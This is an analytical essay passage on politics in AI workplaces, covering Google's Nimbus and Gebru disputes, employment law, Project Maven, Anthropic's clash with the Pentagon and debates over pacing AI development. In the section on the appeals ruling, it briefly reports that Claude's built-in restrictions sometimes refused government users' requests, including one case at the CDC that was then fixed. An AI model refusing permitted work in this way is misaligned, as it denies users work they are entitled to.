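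The first analyst stops other people from working, and a manager could object to that whatever the cause. The second is discussing politics unrelated to the job, and a manager might reasonably worry about wasted time and bad feeling. The third is doing the job. The report is political in the broad sense, but a rule against it would leave the managers knowing less about their own product.

The Nimbus sit-ins were both a disruption and a criticism of a product, so the firings alone do not show which of these Google was punishing. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) quotes a judge's summary of the allegations of Skaf, an employee since 2009 who had criticized Nimbus more quietly before she joined a sit-in. In 2021 she questioned whether Nimbus was consistent with Google's own AI principles, and she later signed a petition against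 it. She says Google "informally flagged" her but did not officially reprimand her. Google fired her in April 2024, the day after a sit-in she had helped to plan and had joined. This sequence fits the company's claim that it was punishing disruption.

Skaf's account of the message boards is less favourable to Google. On 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel, moderators advised staff not to discuss the conflict and to post only in support of colleagues. That December, she reported a message that said "Israel will prevail". The moderators left it up, apparently because its author had posted it before the new guidance. When she then posted a Palestinian flag with the words "Palestine will prevail", the moderators removed it and temporarily banned her from the platform.

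If her account is right, the moderators applied a rule that did not mention either side. The rule was meant to be neutral, but it had an unequal effect because the cutoff came just after an attack on Israel, when expressions of sympathy for Israelis were probably common, and before most of the deaths in Gaza. The moderators could have avoided much of the problem by removing both messages or leaving both up.

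Some criticism of products involves no disruption. *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than 550 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools use Search without AI. People of any party might worry about what AI does to children's schoolwork, so a manager who called the petition "politics" would be stretching the word to cover any disagreement with the company.

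### The paper that Google did not want to publish

A dispute over a research paper in late 2020 led to the departure of both leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had helped show that facial analysis software failed on dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but almost never on white men, according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

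Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others had written a paper on large language models. They asked whether such models could be too big, and they raised four main concerns:

- Training large models uses a lot of energy. Wealthy organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change does most harm to poor communities.
- Text from the internet contains racist and sexist language and under-represents people with little access to it. A dataset too large to document also makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for its contents.
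- Work on ever larger models draws effort away from approaches that might need less data and energy.
- The models produce fluent text without understanding it, so they can mislead people. The paper recalls a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

The claim about understanding is now the least convincing, because language models have become far more capable than the paper suggested they would. Some of the other concerns are now routine topics in the field. A draft that VentureBeat obtained also contains a political judgement, in the broad sense, that most language technology mainly serves "those who already have the most privilege in society".

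Gebru and her co-authors submitted the paper to FAccT. In November a Google vice president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had objected and how they had reached their decision. She said she would take her name off the paper if Google met her conditions, and would otherwise agree a date to leave. On 1 December she sent a critical email to an internal group for women and their allies. The next day Google told her it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect.

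### Google's reasons and Gebru's account

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, explained the decision in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that it was approved and submitted without waiting for the reviewers. He said the reviewers thought it ignored too much relevant research. According to Dean, the paper discussed the environmental impact and bias of large models but left out newer work on making them more efficient and less biased. He also regretted that Gebru had told hundreds of colleagues to stop working on diversity programmes.

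Data Center Dynamics reports that Gebru wanted the names of everyone who had given feedback, and that Dean would not tell her. He wrote that Google respected "her decision to resign". Gebru says she never offered to resign, and members of her team agreed that Google had fired her. Both sides describe much the same exchange of messages. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google chose the day and gave her no chance to negotiate it.

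Gebru said that the paper had already passed the usual internal review and that the later review was opaque and irregular (Fortune, 2020). Colleagues supported part of her account in a published analysis, saying that researchers submitted just under half of Google's research papers for internal approval with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of the literature review. If her colleagues were right, Google enforced the two-week rule against Gebru after often ignoring it for others.

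By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed a petition against Timnit Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The petition asked Google Research to commit to research integrity and academic freedom.

### "Sensitive topics" and Mitchell's dismissal

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had begun an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. The sensitive topics also included bias in Google's services, the oil industry, China, Israel, religion and content recommendation systems, according to Insurance Journal's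 version of the report, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. In one, a senior manager reviewing a study of recommendation systems told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. But the draft had said that such systems can promote disinformation and political polarisation, while the published version said they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products.

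A company has legitimate reasons to read its scientists' papers before publication, such as protecting trade secrets and users' privacy, but those reasons don't justify changing the emphasis of the findings. Mitchell told Reuters that if Google blocked its experts' papers for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship". Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

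In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account. She had reportedly used a program to search her messages for examples of how the company had mistreated Gebru. Google fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by copying confidential documents and other employees' private information out of the company. Mitchell's dismissal is harder to assess than Gebru's, because few people outside Google know what she copied. An employer can reasonably punish the removal of colleagues' private data, but an employee who suspects discrimination may have no other way to collect evidence, since the records belong to the employer.

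On the same day, Google said it had finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure and would change how it handled research reviews and some employees' departures. It did not publish the findings. Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, had said he was stunned by her dismissal, and left Google that April.

### Quality, conduct, commerce or politics

Google's complaint about the paper's quality had some basis. The published version repeats an outside estimate that one way of developing a large model emits 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021 David Patterson, Dean and colleagues calculated that Google had emitted about 3.2 tonnes when it used this method, roughly one eighty-eighth as much. Their figure came out after the dispute, so Gebru and her co-authors could not have cited it in 2020, but Google's reviewers could have asked for a correction or a caveat.

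The complaint does not account for what Google did. Scientists usually fix gaps in a literature review by revising the paper, and FAccT's reviewers accepted this one. Removing the Google authors' names would not have corrected any mistakes, but it would have kept the company's name off the paper. An employer could want that whether it was worried about its reputation for good research or its reputation in general.

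Gebru's email to colleagues may explain why Google ended her employment at once instead of discussing a date. The vice president's message on 2 December said that parts of the email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. But the email cannot explain why Google told her to withdraw the paper, because Google gave that order before she sent the email.

Commercial interest fits more of the facts. Google was already using a large language model in its search engine, and product leaders were among those who objected to the paper. VentureBeat argues that Gebru and her colleagues had merely described well-understood problems with models that Google and its competitors were using. The sensitive-topics review shows that Google was willing to soften other papers about its products. But Google evidently tolerated some criticism, since it had hired Gebru when she was already a known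 critic of the industry, and Dean had encouraged her to think about the possible downsides of language models. Also, nobody has published a message in which an executive says the paper would cost money.

Partisan politics explains very little of the dispute. Dean did not call the authors left-wing, and he defended Google's diversity programmes against Gebru's criticism that they achieved nothing. She had complained that the company ignored its stated commitment to diversity. Fortune notes that only 3.4% of Google's American employees were Black that year. Many of her supporters therefore saw her treatment as part of a political problem in the broad sense, about who has power at the company and whom it listens to.

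Most plausibly, the dispute began because managers disliked the risk the paper posed to Google's reputation or products, and ended because Gebru openly challenged their authority. The anonymous reviewers' comments could help test this, as could records of how Google treated other teams' papers that arrived late or had a thin literature review. If the company often withdrew such papers, its explanation would be much more credible.

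The case is awkward for people who want ethics staff to describe the risks and leave the choices to executives, because executives can only choose well if staff report risks that the executives would prefer not to hear about. The public also needs to hear about unwelcome findings if a company presents its employees' papers as science. Suppose a company's researchers complete ten studies that favour its products and ten that do not, and the company publishes all the favourable studies but only half of the others. Two thirds of the published studies would favour its products, even if every one of them was accurate. Du Bois's argument for public trust in science would then count against the company's managers rather than its researchers.

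### What no-politics rules do to a workforce

There is little good evidence about how rules against politics affect hiring, retention or honesty at work. Most of it consists of stories about two companies, Coinbase and Basecamp. Basecamp, a small software company, banned political discussion on its internal platforms in 2021, after a dispute over a list of customers' "funny" names turned into an argument about diversity. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that nearly 30% of Basecamp's employees chose to leave, while Stanford's case study puts the figure at over a third. Basecamp had fewer than 60 employees, so the gap between the two figures could be only three or four people.

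The leaders of both companies later said the rules had made their organisations stronger. They may be right, but they are judging their own decisions, and the people best placed to contradict them have left. Both companies paid people to leave, and nobody knows how many employees would have left without the money, or how many would have left if the arguments had continued. There appears to be no controlled study of such a rule.

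The management scholar Vanessa Burbano ran a field experiment on what happens when an employer itself takes a political position. She hired people through an online labour market and told some of them the employer's position on which toilets transgender people should use. Workers who disagreed with the employer did less extra work, while agreement had no significant effect. This supports Armstrong's decision to keep Coinbase out of most public controversies. However, the experiment did not test forbidding employees to discuss them, and results from short online jobs may not apply to long-term employment.

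For AI ethics, the most important effect of such rules is on candour, which a company could measure. It could introduce a rule in half of its offices first, then compare how many concerns about products staff raised in each half. It could also ask them anonymously whether they had kept any concerns to themselves. If employees under the rule stopped arguing about elections but reported as many faults as before, Pichai's mixture of prohibitions would look harmless. If they reported fewer, some had probably concluded that criticising a product counted as politics.

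Contracts can discourage such criticism more directly. In November 2026 employees of Google DeepMind in London complained that a clause forbidding them to disparage the company stopped them from warning the public about AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, says dozens of staff discussed the clause in an internal group and that it is unclear whether Google could enforce it. British law already voids terms that prevent workers from reporting crimes or dangers to health and safety through the proper channels, but it is less likely to help someone who thinks a lawful product is unjust.

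### What American law protects

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not stop a private company from banning political talk at work. Employees in the United States must rely on narrower laws for protection.

The most important legal limit on company rules against politics at work is the National Labor Relations Act, which protects most private-sector employees whether or not they belong to a union. Section 7 covers joint action for "mutual aid or protection", as quoted in Foley & Lardner's *NLRB Advice Memo Concludes Noncompete Agreements Do Not Violate the National Labor* (2026). This can include political action. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who wanted to hand out a newsletter criticising the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. But the Court added that the Act does not protect action too weakly linked to people's interests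 as employees.

The National Labor Relations Act clearly protects workers who petition for protection against layoffs, but it probably doesn't protect most objections to AI products. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports that 4,500 Google workers signed such a petition in July 2026. That same month, lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, considered the case of two Microsoft employees. The company had fired them for holding a protest on its campus in 2024 against its cloud contracts with the Israeli government. Security staff had repeatedly asked the organisers to move to public land nearby.

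NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) concludes that the firings were lawful. The protesters wanted Microsoft to cut its ties with Israel and wanted to raise awareness and money for Gaza. None of these aims would have improved their working conditions. Their invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to an older petition with one demand about employees' safety, but the lawyers considered this connection too remote. They also rejected the argument that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its profits, and finally its employees' pay. They wrote that, under earlier decisions, the Act does not cover efforts to influence a company's product or general direction.

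On this interpretation, the Act does not protect an engineer who says that a hiring system is unfair to applicants, though it probably does if the complaint is about unfairness to the company's own staff. An ethics team's product reviews could therefore go unprotected even if they were all correct. The Act also excludes supervisors, so it probably would not have helped Gebru, who managed a team.

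The memo does not bind the Board or the courts (Decker, 2026), and a lawyer quoted by McCarter & English thinks a board under another administration could decide differently. In 2024 the Board protected a Home Depot worker in Minnesota who had refused to remove a "Black Lives Matter" slogan from a uniform. It did so because colleagues had been complaining about racism in the store. A federal appeals court set that decision aside in November 2025 because the Board had not properly considered the company's reasons for banning political slogans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sides With Home Depot Over NLRB in BLM Dispute* (2025). The Board's general counsel now wants to overturn the 2024 decision altogether.

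Discrimination law offers another route, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to punish people for opposing discrimination at work. The Nimbus protesters had objected to the contract, but they had also accused Google of tolerating harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees. In September 2025 a federal judge in California let several of them continue suing for retaliation. Google argued that their conduct was too disruptive to be protected, but the judge wanted to see the evidence before deciding. In July 2026 a judge in New York also let part of Skaf's case go forward. Neither ruling means that the protesters have won, and discrimination law would not help an employee who objected only to the contract.

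California, where Google and many other AI companies have their headquarters, bars employers from forbidding employees to take part in politics or using the threat of dismissal to change their political activity. *Politics in a California Workplace* (Kelley and Torres, 2024) explains that the state's Supreme Court has defined political activity to include promoting a cause as well as a candidate. This seems broad enough to cover a campaign against a cloud contract. But an employer is liable only if it acted from a political motive, and Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester* warns that a company may dismiss people whose activities significantly disrupt its business. Employees are therefore much safer campaigning in the evening than occupying an executive's office.

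Since 2025 California has also tried to stop companies from punishing employees who skip meetings at which the employer gives its opinion on politics or religion. Business groups sued over the law, SB 399, and a federal judge blocked it. On 29 October 2026 a federal appeals court kept it blocked while the case continues. Judge Tallman (2026) wrote for the court in *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* that the law probably violates employers' freedom of speech because it applies only when they talk about certain subjects. For now, a Californian company could ban political debate among its staff during working hours and still require them to attend a meeting where it argues for a bill in Congress.

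## Disputes over military use and AI safety among employees, companies and governments

The Google and Microsoft employees who held sit-ins and protests in 2024 wanted their companies to stop serving a foreign government. Other disputes concerned the American armed forces, or how fast anyone should build more powerful AI. In some of these, executives set the ethical limits themselves, and their opponents included the US president.

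### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to publish a policy that the company would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees, or roughly one in twenty, eventually signed the letter, and about a dozen people resigned.

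Google said that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. The employees had expected this answer, and wrote that once the military had the technology it could easily use it for other tasks, and that Google could not outsource moral responsibility for what it built. Their position is the opposite of Richard Jeffrey's division of labour, in which developers supply the figures and officials decide how to act on them.

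In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the next year. Pichai then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The weapons ban covered technologies whose principal purpose was to cause or directly facilitate injury, and people could reasonably disagree about whether software that sorts drone footage does that.

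The employees' position was political in the broad sense, because they objected to how a state used force. It was not obviously partisan, since presidents of both parties had ordered drone strikes. Google's executives still made the final decision, as they should under the separation view, although they might well have renewed the contract if the employees had not protested.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not build from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI. They thought democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted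 principles of international law in the new version.

Google replaced one moral argument with another rather than saying that military ethics was none of a supplier's business. It also had a commercial motive that Hassabis and Manyika did not discuss, since OpenAI had dropped its own blanket ban on military use a year earlier and the Pentagon was a growing customer. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, said the change erased the work of many people who had pushed for ethical limits at the company. The change also shows that a voluntary pledge gives little protection, because the company that made it can withdraw it at any time.

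### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

In 2026 another company, Anthropic, kept its limits and the government punished it. Most of the agreed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit.

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the agencies to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce these limits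 by technical means, so the limits existed only in its terms.

That autumn the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

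Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. He had also used the word "woke" in his 2025 order on AI purchasing. Hegseth then announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but his formal letter in early March covered only purchases for national security systems. One of the laws behind the label dates from 2010, and the department's own instructions had described its targets as foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements".

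### What each side thought it was entitled to decide

Hegseth made the same argument about legitimacy that critics of ethics teams make. He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Congress decides which surveillance and weapons are lawful, and commanders answer to an elected president. On this view, a company that adds its own prohibitions makes military policy without being elected.

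The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds the practical argument that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates a risk in military operations even if it intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either limit, an arrangement no commander could rely on in battle.

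Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only that a company may decide what it sells, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He gave different reasons for the two limits.

Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Tests could partly settle this, but how reliable it must be depends on how bad the mistakes are, as with the fraud system's threshold. Suppose that attacking a civilian by mistake is 19 times as bad as letting an enemy fighter go. By the same formula, the weapon should fire only if the probability that its target is a fighter is above 19/(19 + 1), or 0.95. A commander who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would accept any probability above 0.5, and would approve a system that Anthropic would not.

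On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An official who can legally read scattered records about people could use a model to combine them into a file on every citizen. This objection is a political judgement about privacy, and making Claude more reliable would not resolve it.

Both sides could be right about what they were entitled to decide. Officials can choose which weapons the country uses, but that doesn't give them the right to make a particular company build them, just as Parliament could legalise abortion and still excuse doctors who object. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. His complaint about a veto would be much stronger if nobody else could do the work, or if every capable company adopted the same two limits, because companies would then be setting national policy. It is also stronger against conditions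 on a product already in use than against a refusal to sell. Trump allowed up to six months for replacing Claude, and in a war the military might need a replacement sooner.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
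| Decision | For Anthropic, on 27 August 2026 | For the government, by two judges to one, on 25 September 2026 |
| Why the court thought the department acted | To make an example of a critic | Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. The department had first argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. The only remaining claim was that officials could not trust the company. In his memo supporting the label, Michael had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

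Lin also compared what officials said with what they did. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. In April the government began discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in sensitive work. One would not expect officials who feared sabotage to do either.

The majority in Washington, however, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. They held that the president and the secretary must balance such risks. The dissenting judge,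 Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The evidence about refusals is less damaging to Anthropic than it sounds. Lin examined one refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The government's better evidence is the disagreement about the overseas operation, because officials could not be sure how Anthropic would interpret its terms next time. But Amodei had told them, before the government applied the label, that he did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

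The rulings conflict partly because the courts applied different laws, but also because they disagreed about the department's motive. Tuli (2026) had argued in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that judges must distinguish genuine security judgements from pretexts. Lin did this by asking whether officials had acted as if they believed the danger was real. That test seems fair because it lets a judge look for dishonesty without claiming to know more about warfare than the Pentagon.

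The litigation continues. Lin's ruling was still in effect on 25 September. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a Pentagon official insisted after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

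### Support from rivals' employees

In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic "in their personal capacities", according to Clearinghouse's *Case*, a summary of the Washington lawsuit. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, so its employees were opposing a penalty on Anthropic that could bring OpenAI business. The brief fits the University of Chicago's model of neutrality because the employees spoke only for themselves.

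Former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute also backed Anthropic in that case, so it is hard to describe its supporters as the radical left. The only outside brief supporting the government came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. People choose whether to file briefs, so the filings don't measure public opinion, and many of those who filed may have opposed the penalty without agreeing with Anthropic's two limits.

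Amodei also attributed the dispute partly to partisanship. In an internal memo that leaked in March, he told staff that the department disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, because it supported AI regulation, and because it had kept to its limits. The first two reasons may have contributed, but the third is enough to explain how the dispute began, since the two sides had been arguing over contract terms for months.

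The Anthropic dispute is a hard test for the separation view because different versions of the view support different sides. In the Maven case, staff opposed a contract that their executives had signed, and people who hold any version of the view could tell the staff to leave the decision to somebody else. At Anthropic, the executives set the limits. Someone who wants company leadership to make the value choices should accept those limits, while someone who wants the law or the public to decide has reason to side with Hegseth, at least where Congress has allowed the use. Telling employees to keep their politics out of their work does not help to choose between these two versions.

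Milton Friedman's objection is also weaker here than usual. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its stated purposes go beyond profit, and Amodei said the limits were essential to the reasons for founding it. Its investors could therefore expect its executives to act on conscience, and they have little reason to complain when that happens.

These disputes are a poor sample of how suppliers and armies deal with each other, because they became public through leaks, resignations and lawsuits. Companies that quietly accept the Pentagon's terms or decide not to bid do not make the news. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other vendors had never raised such concerns. Researchers could get a better picture by randomly sampling government AI contracts and recording which ones limit the use of the product, who asked for the limit, and whether the supplier kept the work.

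### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees and executives also came to agree on a wider question, the speed of AI development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors.

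In September Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down where necessary, admit independent evaluators and coordinate around common safety standards. *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, broadly endorsed this and promised to have independent evaluators inside his company. Hassabis had already proposed an industry-funded standards body, modelled partly on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

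A rule against politics at work would not have kept these companies out of politics, because their leaders were making similar demands, though it might have made the leaders less likely to do so. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026), which summarises an Axios report, describes a small group of elite researchers who publicly criticise their employers and push them towards stronger safety measures. Its example of their influence is the decision by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to abandon plans for another $25 million in political spending.

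Some of these researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and competitors would hire them immediately, so they risk much less by speaking out than the employees Google fired after the Nimbus protests. If companies tolerate political opinions from staff who are expensive to replace but punish other staff for expressing them, they are responding to bargaining power rather than applying the separation view.

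The proposals also differ in how well they meet the demand that law or the public decide. An executive who asks Congress for a law leaves the decision with elected legislators, who can refuse. A contract limit like Anthropic's takes effect unless the customer goes elsewhere. Common standards that a few companies write for themselves are the hardest to defend as legitimate if other developers have to follow them, because nobody elected the companies and the other developers had no say.

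### Objections about market power, cost and ideology

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, made this last objection. It warned that a safety regime built around a few dominant firms could become "a cartel by any other name", especially if the government exempted them from competition law. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, still called for mandatory transparency and independent testing, and its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told Nolan "we absolutely need regulation". Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument does not depend on any political position.

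Concern about market power also helped defeat Hassabis's proposal. Nolan cites a Wall Street Journal report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Elon Musk separately contacted Trump to oppose it. They worried that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would shape the new body's rules and gain more power, and Trump did not go ahead with it. Yet Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown the next month, since he could believe that AI is dangerous and still not trust his competitors to write the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, similarly called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

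Huang and Zuckerberg also denied that new rules are needed. Huang said that safety and speed do not conflict. Zuckerberg argued that firms already have good commercial reasons to be careful, because customers will reject agents that misbehave and courts will make companies pay for harm. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to work on security and safety.

This argument relies on incentives and works best for harms that a company's own customers would notice. Suppose a company can earn an extra $50 million by launching a model early, with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100 million, so launching early is bad for society overall. But if courts would make the company pay for only 30% of the damage, its expected liability is $30 million and it still expects to profit from launching early. Zuckerberg's case therefore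 depends on how much of the damage companies would have to pay for, and a company that went bankrupt would not pay for all of it.

Other critics objected to the people involved. George Rasley, who edits the website Conservative HQ, criticized METR in *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and according to the article, Amodei wanted it as a watchdog. Rasley called its staff globalists who believe in "open borders" and "genderless pronouns". He also objected to their links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and cited a New York Post article about possible conflicts of interest between METR and Anthropic.

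The conflict of interest is the stronger charge, because anyone can check who pays METR and whether its staff have worked for Anthropic or own shares in it. An evaluator's opinions about borders do not affect how well a model performs on a test, and other evaluators with access to the model could repeat the test. Those opinions could matter more if METR could decide which risks justify stopping a product, since that requires weighing one group's losses against another's. Rasley would then have a reasonable argument for including conservatives among the evaluators, but not for excluding everyone who disagrees with him.

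Rasley and Hegseth both attacked an ethical position as ideology while recommending one of their own. Rasley writes that he would be less sceptical of a model whose highest values included the Ten Commandments, the Bible and the US Constitution. Hegseth accused Anthropic of a stance incompatible with American principles and wanted to replace Claude with a "more patriotic service".

People who hold the inseparability view would expect this, but they cannot object to Rasley or Hegseth merely for bringing politics into AI ethics, because they think everyone does. They have to argue that loyalty, faith or military strength deserves less weight in the particular case than privacy or caution, and they have to argue it to people who start from the opposite conviction. Supporters who are used to criticising companies for false neutrality have had less practice at making that argument.

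Nolan calls the quarrel a culture war, and Trump, who dismissed the calls for a slowdown, helped make it one. In 2024, McClain and colleagues found the public less divided over regulation. Voters may now follow their parties' leaders and become more divided, as they have on other subjects. Pollsters could test this by describing the same safety rule to two groups of voters and telling only one group which politicians support it.
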